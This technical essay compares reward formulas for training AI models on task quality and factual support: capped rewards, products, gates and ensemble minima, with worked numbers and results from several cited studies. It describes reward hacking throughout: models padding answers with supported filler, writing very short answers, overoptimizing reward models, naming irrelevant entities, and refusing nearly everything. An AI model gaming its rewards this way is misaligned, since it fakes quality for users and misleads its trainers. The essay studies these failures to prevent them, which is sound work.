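Gaps of this size occur in current practice. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents that research a question and write a report. Its reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.70 on the rubric score, 0.15 on citations, and 0.05 each on format, searching and length. Perfect citations can make up for a deficit of 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, in the rubric score. The four smaller terms together can make up for 0.43, the same as in the w = 0.3 row. If a report scored 0.3 on the rubric and 0.9 on citations, those two terms would add up to 0.345. Capping the citation score at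 the rubric score would reduce that to 0.255.

The two bounds are proportional to T, so they also apply to averages and can be checked against published results. Pham and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on a reward for supported sentences alone. The reward rose to 98.9 out of 100, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the exact-match score, which checks for the expected answer, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. With exact match as T and w = 0.3, the untrained model's average capped reward would have been at least 0.7 × 45.5, or 31.9. The trained model's would have been at most 27.6, so the capped reward would have fallen whatever the untrained model's F was.

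That model raised F by copying from its sources and writing very little, not by padding. The cap works against very short answers as well as padded ones because it applies to any answer whose F exceeds its T.

Larger weights leave more room for the capped reward to rise while T falls. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama on ELI5 with w = 0.5, T fell from 21.7 to 14.8. The average capped reward would have been at least 10.9 before training and at most 14.8 afterwards, so the bounds alone can't rule out an increase.

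### How the incentives change at T = F

The plain sum has the same incentives everywhere. The capped reward has two sets, depending on which score is lower:

| | Gain per unit of T | Gain per unit of F |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 − w | w |
| Capped reward, F below T | 1 − w | w |
| Capped reward, F above T | 1 | 0 |

With w = 0.3, improving T by 0.10 adds 0.07 to the reward if the support score F is below T, and 0.10 if F stays above T. The extra 0.03 is credit for support that the answer already had but that the cap had excluded from the bonus. When T and F are equal, raising F alone adds nothing, raising T alone by 0.10 adds 0.07, and raising both by 0.10 adds the full 0.10.

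A developer who switches from the plain sum to the cap and keeps the same w therefore weakens the pressure for factuality. If answers were spread evenly over all combinations of T and F, F would exceed T half the time, and the average gain per unit of F would be w/2. If F usually exceeds T, the average gain is lower.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with a ceiling having this effect. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, they trained a customer-support agent with a bonus for looking up the right documents, and capped the sum of this bonus and the main score at 1. The hallucination rate was 26.7% with a bonus coefficient of 0.2 and 30.7% with a coefficient of 0.4. They suggest that the larger bonus let answers reach the ceiling with less grounding and coverage, which left less incentive to improve either. This is a single comparison, and the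 ceiling was fixed at 1 rather than at T, but in both cases the reward stops increasing once it reaches the ceiling.

A guarantee about which answer ranks higher doesn't limit the size of the training signal. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows this for a reward that adds a small, bounded extra term to a reward for agreeing with the majority answer. The extra term can never put a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But when every answer in a group agrees, GRPO's rescaling turns differences in the extra term into full-sized advantages, even if its coefficient is small.

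The plain sum has the same weakness. If four answers all have T = 0.5 and their F values are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3 at any w above zero. If the highest F comes from filler, training strongly reinforces filler. Under the cap, all four get 0.50 and their advantages are zero. But if all four had T = 0.95, every F would be below the cap, and the capped reward would produce the same advantages as the plain sum.

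### When the cap stops padding

The argument that a capped reward makes padding pointless has three premises:

- Padding does not raise T.
- F is already at least as high as T.
- T and F share a scale, so that 0.6 on one stands for about the same level of quality as 0.6 on the other.

When the factuality score F is already above the task-quality score T, filler that raises F further doesn't change the reward, because the smaller score is still T. If the filler makes the answer worse, the reward falls by as much as T does. Under the plain sum with w = 0.3, the drop in T would lower the reward by only 70% of that amount.

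Padding can raise T, depending on how the developers measure it. If the judge scores long answers higher, padding raises T, and the capped reward passes on that increase in full too. Rubric scores can also be inflated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the usual rubric score is itself a weighted sum, so a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the points by meeting easier ones. In the earlier four-criterion example, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, an answer that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, which is higher than the 0.59 for meeting only the essential and important ones. Filler that satisfied an optional criterion would raise both T and the cap on F.

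F often exceeds T, but not always. In the citation experiments by Yuan and colleagues, average F was higher than average T before training for both models and both sets of questions. Long professional reports can start with less support. In the first reinforcement learning stage for the smaller Thomson model, Chen and colleagues found that the cited sources fully supported only about 47% of claims at the start and 65% by the end. If F were that share, a report with a task score of 0.8 would have stayed below its cap throughout.

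The shared scale matters because the formula compares T and F directly. Under the plain sum, rescaling F has the same effect as changing the weight w, so a developer can correct a mismatch by adjusting w. Under the cap, no value of w can correct it, because the formula compares T and F before applying the weight. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2016) calls the assumption that all criteria use the same scale "rarely justified in practice".

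Zhang and colleagues standardise each score within its group before adding their reward components. This puts the scores on one scale, but a high F then means only that an answer has better support than the others in its group. Taking the minimum of the standardised scores would compare the answer's relative standing on F and T, and would no longer guarantee that the reward never exceeds the original T.

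### Padding below the cap

When F is below T, the capped reward is the plain sum, so padding can raise it just as it could without the cap. In the earlier answer, six of the ten claims are supported, so F is 0.6. If T = 0.8 and w = 0.3, the reward is 0.74. Adding ten supported filler claims raises F to 0.8 and the reward to 0.80, if T doesn't change.

If the filler does lower T, F is then above T and the reward equals the new T. The padded answer still gets the higher reward unless its T drops to 0.74 or lower. Under the plain sum, T would have to drop to about 0.71, so the cap makes only a small difference here.

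The cap does limit how far the padding goes. Another 20 filler claims would raise F to 0.9 and the plain sum to 0.83, while the capped reward would stay at 0.80. In general, an answer with s supported claims out of n reaches its cap after

k = (nT − s) / (1 − T)

filler claims, rounded up. For the ten-claim answer, this gives:

| T | Reward before padding | Filler claims needed to reach the cap | Reward at the cap |
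|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 30 | 0.90 |

Padding can therefore raise the reward the most for answers that do the task well but have weak support. Readers may also be least likely to suspect filler in these answers.

The cap also removes a difference in reward between padding an answer and correcting it. At T = 0.8, the model could delete the four unsupported claims instead of adding ten trivial ones. The plain sum gives 0.86 for deleting and 0.80 for padding. The capped reward gives 0.80 for both, because each brings F up to T or beyond. Under the cap, deleting earns a higher reward than padding only if deleting also raises T or padding lowers T.

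The amount of padding that still raises the reward depends on how much each filler claim lowers T. At T = 0.8, the first filler claim raises F by 0.036, enough to offset a fall in T of 0.016. The tenth raises F by 0.011 and offsets a fall of less than 0.005. A judge that grades in whole points from 1 to 10 changes T in steps of about 0.1, so a single filler claim probably won't change its grade.

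Making relevance part of T gives filler a more dependable cost. Suppose that 20% of T is the share of claims that are relevant to the question, and that all ten original claims are relevant. Adding ten filler claims halves that share and lowers T from 0.80 to 0.70. The reward falls from 0.74 to 0.70, so padding no longer pays. In general, for an answer below its cap whose original claims are all relevant, padding stops paying once relevance makes up more than

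w(1 − F) / (1 − w)

of T. Here that comes to about 17%. The same threshold applies under the plain sum, so below the cap it is the relevance check that deters padding. It works only as well as the judge can recognise filler.

Thomson's developers use this approach without a cap. One of their rewards scores the relevance of each claim. Another sorts sentences into those that would change the advice if removed, those that support it, and those that are non-essential. They also score citation diversity, which they describe as a guard against padding. This score divides the number of distinct sources by a discounted count of all citations, so citing one source twice gives 0.71 instead of 1. It would not penalize filler drawn from new sources.

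### Published relatives of the formula

A grounding bonus can be capped without depending on the quality of the answer. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by following links between known facts. Its reward adds a score for the final answer to a bonus for reasoning that follows the right links. The bonus has the same fixed maximum for right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer can still earn all of it. The customer-support reward of Stoianov and colleagues is closer to a cap based on quality. It normally caps an answer's coverage at how well the answer meets the customer's need, but it then multiplies the result by factual precision.

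If T can only be 0 or 1, capping F at T, multiplying it by T and adding it only for successful answers are all the same rule. The smaller of T and F then equals T × F, so a wrong answer gets 0 and a right answer gets (1 − w) + wF. The rules differ when T can take values between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues used an all-or-nothing relevance score in their work on factual reasoning. With that score as T, a capped reward would have given the answer about Leon Wildes and immigration law 0 unless the judge preferred it.

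## Products, gates and thresholds as alternatives to the cap

With w = 0.3, the capped reward is still 0.63 for an impressive answer with no supported claims. Developers who find this too high can choose a formula that penalizes a low F more heavily. Published designs mostly do this by multiplying the scores or by adding a gate, which is a factor or threshold that lets one score count only when another is high enough.

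### Five other formulas

- The product is T × F.
- The minimum alone is min(T, F), which is the capped reward with w = 1.
- The harmonic mean is 2TF / (T + F). It lies below the ordinary average, and further below it when the scores are far apart.
- The multiplied bonus is (1 − w)T + w·T·F, so F earns credit in proportion to T.
- The threshold gate pays (1 − w)T, and adds wF only if T reaches a set level.

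Here are the scores of the same four invented answers, with w = 0.3 and the threshold at T = 0.5:

| Formula | Padded and poor (T 0.2, F 1.0) | Middling and thinly sourced (T 0.5, F 0.1) | Sound and supported (T 0.8, F 0.8) | Impressive and unsupported (T 0.9, F 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Capped reward | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0 |
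| Minimum alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Multiplied bonus | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Threshold gate | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The product, the minimum and the harmonic mean all give the unsupported answer zero. But they also give the padded answer at least twice as much as the middling one, whereas the capped reward ranks the middling one higher. This happens because the three formulas treat T and F symmetrically, so a poor answer with perfect sources scores the same as a perfect answer with poor sources. Giving the scores different powers helps only a little. T^0.7 × F^0.3 gives the padded answer 0.32 and the middling one 0.31, and the unsupported answer still gets 0.

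The three symmetric formulas don't reliably stop padding either. Take the earlier answer whose F rose from 0.60 to 0.80 through filler while its T fell from 0.70 to 0.65:

| Formula | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.670 | 0.695 |
| Capped reward | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| Product | 0.420 | 0.520 |
| Minimum alone | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.646 | 0.717 |
| Multiplied bonus | 0.616 | 0.611 |
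| Threshold gate | 0.670 | 0.695 |

Only the capped reward and the multiplied bonus score the original answer higher than the padded one. The product does worse here than the plain sum, because padding raises the product by 24% and the sum by only 4%. On a poor answer with T = 0.2, filler that lifts F from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplies the product by five and raises the harmonic mean from 0.20 to 0.33, but leaves the minimum at 0.20.

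### How the multiplied bonus differs from the cap

With the multiplied bonus, the reward equals T × (1 − w + wF). The factor in brackets runs from 1 − w to 1, so the reward lies between (1 − w)T and T, the same range as under the cap. The two formulas differ most when T and F are both 0.5, where the difference is w/4, or 0.075 at w = 0.3.

The capped and multiplied bonuses differ more in their incentives than in their values. The capped bonus stops rising once F reaches T, whereas the multiplied bonus rises by wT per unit of F across the whole range. For an answer with T = 0.8, raising F from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.048 to the multiplied bonus and nothing to the capped one. A developer who wants every claim in a good report to have support may therefore prefer the multiplied bonus.

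The drawback is that filler always raises the reward unless it lowers T. In the padding example above, T has to drop by more than 6.4% before padding stops raising the reward. The multiplied bonus also lacks one of the cap's guarantees, that no worse answer can outrank an answer whose F is at least as high as its T. For example, under the multiplied bonus, an answer with T = 0.80 and F = 0.80 gets 0.752, while a slightly worse one with T = 0.76 and F = 1.0 gets 0.76.

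Unlike the cap, the multiplied bonus doesn't need T and F to share a scale, because the two are never compared. If a strict checker halves every F, the developer can undo the effect by raising w, which isn't possible under the cap.

### A test with right and wrong answers

*Chaining the Evidence* comes closest to directly testing these formulas against the plain sum. It trains search agents on questions that take several steps to answer, and T is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When T takes only these two values, the multiplied bonus and the capped reward are identical. The paper uses this formula with w = 0.3.

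Its F is based on a list of the single facts an agent has to establish to solve each question. A language model writes this list before training. A fact counts if the agent's response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. F is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share in the group. Unlike a share of supported claims, this score can't be raised with filler, because the list of facts comes from the question.

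The paper reports tests of a 4-billion-parameter model, trained in several ways, on four sets of difficult search questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Right answer only (w = 0) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Citation bonus for every answer | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
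| Bonus for right answers only, w = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Bonus for right answers only, w = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Bonus for right answers only, w = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |

Adding the bonus to every answer's reward, as the plain sum does, gave worse results than using no bonus. Adding it only for right answers, at w = 0.3, gave the best results on all four sets. Both rewards used the same measure of support, so the difference comes from how they combined it with T.

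*Chaining the Evidence* traces the damage to groups with few correct answers, or with many answers that scored zero for exceeding the length limit. Suppose five of eight answers exceed the limit and the other three are wrong, with F values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Under the plain sum, those three score 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, all above the group average of 0.075. The first has an advantage of +2.1, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, all eight score zero and the group has no effect on training.

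The results also fell when w went from 0.3 to 0.5, probably because of how right answers compare with each other. In a group where most answers are right, those with little support score below the average, and a larger w pushes them further down. Wrong answers can't have overtaken right ones, because a right answer with F = 0 still gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.

Agents can still abuse F when only right answers earn the bonus. Without the paper's requirement that facts connect to the final answer, agents learned to name entities that fitted a single fact but had nothing to do with the answer, and the score on xbench-DeepSearch fell from 54.0 to 47.7.

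### A smooth gate for partly right answers

When T can take values between 0 and 1, developers have to decide how quickly the bonus should grow with T. The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a gate for this case. The gate replaced a weighted sum under which a search agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The weighted sum had five components. T measured word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. A grounding term rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three penalized frequent tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while grounding reached about 88%. After the run collapsed around step 1,302, Verma doubled the maximum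 length in case the limit was cutting answers off, but the run collapsed again by step 1,416.

The new formula was

reward = T + T·σ(T)·E

where E is the grounding term minus the three penalties, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. The gate, T·σ(T), is 0 when T is 0, 0.05 when T is 0.1, 0.31 when T is 0.5 and 0.73 when T is 1. Since σ(T) only moves from 0.50 to 0.73 over the whole range, most of the gating comes from the plain factor T. This makes the formula a close relative of the multiplied bonus.

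Verma prefers this smooth gate to one that switches between 0 and 1, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That matters little in GRPO, which uses the reward's value and never its derivative. The stronger reason is that the smooth gate rewards an almost-right answer with good sources more than an almost-right guess. At T = 0.4, it adds 24% of the sources' value to the reward, while a gate that opens at T = 0.5 adds nothing.

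If the gate also applies to the penalties, it cancels them along with the grounding bonus when T is 0, so a wrong answer receives the same reward after thirty searches as after one. A developer who wants to discourage pointless searching on failed questions would have to leave the search penalty outside the gate.

There is fairly little evidence for the gate. A comparison run that used the weighted sum without the gate did worse but did not collapse. A run with T alone began repeating tool calls, and Verma stopped it around step 600. Rescaling all components to the same variance also did worse, which Verma attributes to correctness losing its larger share of the signal. The size of the benefit is uncertain because two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma considers the model's rank settled but not its accuracy.

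### Making the reward depend on factuality

A gate can give credit for factuality only if the task score is high enough. Some developers do the reverse and give credit for the task only if the answer is factual. This suits a customer-support agent, because a helpful-sounding but invented statement about a payment can be worse than no answer.

Stoianov and colleagues built several versions of a reward for such an agent and tested each on 500 logged conversations. F is the share of the answer's claims that the agent's retrieved evidence supports. T is coverage, the share of a human operator's verified claims that the answer also makes. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that a judge flagged for unsupported claims or for breaking a service rule, and intent match is the share of responses that addressed what the customer needed.

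| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| F alone | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| T alone | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Harmonic mean of T and F | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Added a bonus for retrieving the right documents | 26.7% | 60.2% |
| Added a factor for following service rules | 17.2% | 59.1% |
| Replaced the harmonic mean with F × (0.3 + 0.7T) | 12.3% | 60.5% |
| Replaced the rule factor with weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% |
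| Added penalties for long or malformed output | 8.6% | 71.5% |

The harmonic mean scored between its two components on both measures. Stoianov and colleagues replaced it because a low T weakens the incentive to raise F. At T = 0.2 and F = 0.5, a small increase in F raises the reward by 0.16 per unit under the harmonic mean and by 0.44 under the new formula, F × (0.3 + 0.7T). At T = 0, the harmonic mean gives no reward however accurate the answer is, while the new formula still gives 0.3 per unit of F. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the switch cut the hallucination rate by 4.9 points and raised intent match by 1.4.

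The factor for service rules brought a larger drop of 9.5 points. It multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is a judge's compliance score. Like the multiplied bonus, it has a floor, so even the worst violation left 40% of the reward. The hallucination judge also counts rule violations, so part of this drop comes from training on something the test measures.

The new formula gives no protection against padding. When F is 1, it reduces to 0.3 + 0.7T, the same as the plain sum with w = 0.3, so the padded answer with T = 0.2 gets 0.44 again. The final reward penalizes filler separately, through a list of ten checks that includes one for excessive elaboration. Each check has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, and failing one lowers the reward by 6% to 30%.

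The final reward also includes the cap mentioned earlier, which limits an answer's coverage score to its score for meeting the customer's need. Suppose an answer repeats 90% of the operator's facts but scores only 0.4 for addressing the customer's problem. The cap lowers its effective T to 0.4, and if F is 1, this part of the reward falls from 0.93 to 0.58. This keeps the answer from earning credit for correct facts that don't help the customer, similar to how min(T, F) treats filler. Stoianov and colleagues did not test this cap separately.

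All the versions that included F lowered intent match well below the untrained model's 89.0%. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. In a nine-day live trial, the final agent closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator. A model fine-tuned on examples closed 82.2%, though it had scored higher on intent match (80.4%). Human reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's conversations and 3.1% of the other model's.

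### Gates with many factors

A search service usually has more than two scores to combine. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained SearchLLM, the model that writes answers in the search function of the social platform RedNote. They sort their scores into two layers. The first holds the requirements that every answer must meet, namely factual grounding, basic quality and correct format. The second measures usefulness, for example whether the answer comes first and whether the text repeats itself. The reward is

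reward = B × U

where U is a weighted average of the usefulness scores and B is the geometric mean of the required ones. (The geometric mean of six scores is the sixth root of their product.) A true geometric mean would be 0 whenever one score is 0, so Wu and colleagues add 0.01 to each score and rescale it. The reward then never reaches exactly zero.

This gate is more lenient than a product, and it gets more lenient as the number of required scores grows. With only one required score, a complete failure leaves 1% of the reward. Apart from the format checks, the paper validates judges for six required scores, three of which concern factuality. If one of the six is 0 and the others are perfect, B is still 0.46. If all three factuality scores are 0 and the other three are perfect, B is 0.10.

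Wu and colleagues compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same scores:

| Group of scores | Before reinforcement learning | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Handling of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better on everything in the table except basic quality, where the difference is tiny. The paper attributes this result to a seesaw effect, in which the weighted sum gives up reliability for usefulness. The final scores don't show such a tradeoff, since the weighted sum improved all three required groups over the starting model, though it improved most of them less than the gate did.

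These scores came from the same judges that were used to train the models, so they are weak evidence of what readers would think. Human experts also preferred the gated model's answers to the baseline models' in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, which gives some independent support. In a live test on RedNote, people repeated their searches 2.81% less often with the gated model than with the model from before reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show how much of the change came from the gate rather than the rest of the training.

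### A penalty that grows with task quality

Multiplying everything by F has a cost early in training, when a model that can't yet do the task may learn to say little in order to avoid mistakes. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical model, try to avoid this by leaving weak answers alone and penalising false claims only in good ones. Their reward is

reward = T − λ(T) × (1 − F)

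where T is a rubric score and 1 − F is the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker refutes or can't confirm. The factor λ(T) is close to 0 when T is below 0.75, is 0.5 when T is 0.85, and is close to 1 when T is above 0.95.

On the four invented answers, this formula gives the padded answer 0.20, the middling one 0.50, the sound one 0.78 and the impressive but unsupported one −0.02. It is the only formula here that both ranks the padded answer below the middling one and puts the unsupported answer last.

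The steepness of λ creates a new problem, however. The penalty can grow faster than T does:

| T | λ(T) | Reward at F = 0.95 | Reward at F = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

At F = 0.95, the reward always rises with T. At F = 0.70, it peaks near T = 0.80, and even a perfect task score earns less than a score of 0.80. A model that can't easily improve F would gain by doing the task slightly worse. Whenever the weighted share of bad claims exceeds 8%, there is some range of T over which the reward falls as T rises. Dou and colleagues report that a version of the model trained without the penalty had 8.3% refuted or unconfirmed claims on average, so many individual answers were probably above 8%. With the capped reward, raising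 T at a fixed F always raises the reward.

The report gives citation padding, which it calls "redundancy-induced dilution", as a reason for its design. It counters padding by merging claims that mean nearly the same thing and weighting each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the response. Merging removes the benefit of repetition. The weighting looks less effective, because a filler claim closely resembles the filler sentence it came from and so gets a high weight. Comparing claims with the question would test relevance more directly.

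The model trained with the penalty scored 65.1 on HealthBench, against 66.2 for the version trained without it. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of unconfirmed claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. In a separate comparison, a constant penalty reduced hallucinations about as much but lowered the HealthBench score much more. Dou and colleagues credit both λ and the new way of counting claims, but they changed the two together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much λ contributed.

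### Thresholds and errors in the task score

A steep gate makes the reward sensitive to small errors in T. In the threshold gate with w = 0.3, an answer with T = 0.49 and F = 1 gets 0.34, and one with T = 0.50 and F = 1 gets 0.65. A judging error of 0.01 here changes the reward as much as a real improvement of 0.44 in T that doesn't cross the threshold. Under the capped reward and the multiplied bonus, an error of 0.01 in T never changes the reward by more than 0.01. Under the Baichuan formula, the same error can change the reward by more than 0.1 if the answer has no support and T is near 0.85.

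Above its threshold, the gate is the plain sum and leaves the same room for padding. An answer with T = 0.5 and F = 1 gets 0.65 and beats the impressive unsupported answer, which gets 0.63. A higher threshold reduces the problem but withholds the bonus from more answers. No single threshold suits every prompt, because nearly all answers may pass on an easy prompt and none on a hard one. The cap adjusts to each answer because it limits F to that answer's own T.

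Benchmarks can use hard thresholds more safely than rewards can. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to questions about images with two pass-or-fail tests. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts on a list that human annotators wrote and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One answer about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature.

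An answer must pass both tests, so a model can't easily score well on one quality alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test in 67.7% of cases, the contradiction test in 58.8%, and both in 46.9%. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 had similar coverage rates, 57.8% and 58.3%, but Grok 4 passed both tests in only 25.7% of cases, compared with 41.8% for GPT-5.1.

Using the same rule as a reward would cause two problems. First, the judge makes mistakes. It passed only 64.2% of the answers that human raters considered sufficient on coverage, with the threshold set at half of the essential facts. Such errors partly cancel out when a benchmark compares models, because they affect all of them, but in training each one removes the entire reward from a good answer. Second, few answers may pass. If a model has a 5% chance of passing on some prompt and writes eight answers, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail.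 They then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Prompts that the model can't answer

On hard prompts, the formulas differ more than their small payments suggest. Suppose four answers all have T = 0.05, with F values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Formula | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.095, 0.155, 0.215, 0.275 | −1.3, −0.4, +0.4, +1.3 |
| Capped reward | 0.05 for all | 0 for all |
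| Product | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −1.3, −0.4, +0.4, +1.3 |
| Minimum alone | 0.05 for all | 0 for all |
| Harmonic mean | 0.080, 0.089, 0.092, 0.094 | −1.6, 0.0, +0.6, +1.0 |
| Multiplied bonus | 0.038, 0.041, 0.044, 0.047 | −1.3, −0.4, +0.4, +1.3 |
| Threshold gate | 0.035 for all | 0 for all |

The multiplied bonus adds at most 0.015 for factuality here, but it produces the same advantages as the plain sum because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The same is true of Verma's smooth gate if E differs between the answers. A gradual gate therefore does not reduce the bonus's effect on training when every answer in the group is equally poor. If filler caused the differences in F, training reinforces filler at full strength. Developers can avoid this by using a version of GRPO that skips the division, or a formula that is completely flat in this region, such as the capped reward.

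If T is exactly 0 for every answer, all the formulas in the table except the plain sum give zero. Verma warns that a gate on a task this hard blocks the behaviour it was meant to shape. The suggested remedies are to fine-tune the model on examples first, give partial credit, or start with easier prompts, so that T is above zero often enough for the gate to open.

A flat reward also has the disadvantage of leaving some invented claims unpenalised. In the example, four of the first answer's five claims are unsupported, but they don't lower the capped reward because F is still higher than T. Someone who asks about an obscure person would be much better served by the fourth answer, provided that its higher F came from leaving out inventions and not from adding filler. A model can't learn that difference from the capped reward or a threshold gate. The customer-support agent's formula, F × (0.3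 + 0.7T), penalises the inventions but also rewards filler.

The best response to such a prompt is often to say that the information isn't available, but a T based on coverage is close to zero for that response. Stoianov and colleagues therefore set the effective T to at least 0.5 when a heuristic identifies an honest refusal of a request that the agent can't answer. They also limit F to 0.6 for responses without factual claims, so a bare refusal with no coverage earns 0.39 from the main formula. The heuristic's accuracy matters a lot, because a refusal is far easier to write than a good answer. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with a fixed refusal reward of only 0.05 learned to refuse nearly everything.

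## What experiments show about taking the minimum of several scores

Researchers have trained models on the minimum of several scores for two reasons. The cap depends on only one of them, and much of the experimental evidence concerns the other.

### Two reasons to take the lowest score

Suppose three fact-checking programs score how well an answer is supported, and they give it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. They all measure the same thing, so at least one is wrong. A cautious developer might use the minimum, 0.3, in case the other two scores are too high because the model has found a way to fool those programs.

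Suppose an answer has a task quality score of T = 0.3 and a factuality score of F = 0.9. Both scores can be right. The cap is meant to keep good sources from making up for a poor answer, and taking the minimum does this.

The difference matters for citation padding because filler claims are supported. Three accurate fact-checkers would all give a padded answer a high score, so their minimum would be high too.

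### The lowest of several reward models

A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can score new answers roughly as those people would. When a language model is trained to get higher scores from a reward model, its answers often improve at first, but then they get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for much smaller ones. The five small models had the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. An answer's score was the mean of the five models' scores, the lowest of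 them, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

One test used best-of-n selection, in which the model writes many answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The test compared three rules for combining the scores of five reward models: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and penalizing disagreement. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three improved on a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, so much of the gain came from using five models rather than from the choice of rule. The minimum did have an advantage over the mean when labels were noisy, because quality eventually declined under the mean but not under the minimum or the disagreement penalty.

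In reinforcement learning with PPO, taking the minimum score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped it without notably lowering quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, however, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found the minimum "inferior to the alternatives", which were the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. Ensembles of five beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately.

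None of these rules corrected errors that all five members shared. Models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. In one case, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't respond to the user.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to make scores from different reward models comparable. A reward model trained on pairs learns only the differences between answers, so all its scores for a prompt can shift by any constant. The minimum might then always come from whichever model had the lowest constant. To prevent this, they added a term to the training that pulls the scores toward zero. T and F need a shared scale for a similar reason, but it is harder to establish because T and F measure different things.

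### One formula for the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste's rules from one formula:

effective score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each reward model's score, and β controls how cautious the result is. The derivation assumes an opponent who can shift weight toward the lower scores but incurs a penalty for doing so. When β is large, the penalty is large and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score.

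If four reward models give an answer 0.8 and a fifth gives it 0.3, the formula works out as follows:

| β | Effective score |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 (the mean) |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Near zero | 0.30 (the minimum) |

The disagreement penalty, in the form mean − variance/(2β), is exact when the scores follow a bell curve. Otherwise the penalty can be too large. In this example, at β = 0.01, the formula gives −1.8, far below any of the five scores.

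According to Hahami and colleagues, the minimum suits a developer who expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong. In other cases it discards the information in the other four scores, which they say is why it performed poorly in the work of Eisenstein and colleagues. The derivation does not justify using min(T, F), because it assumes that the scores all estimate one unknown reward, which T and F do not.

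### Rewards that require several qualities at once

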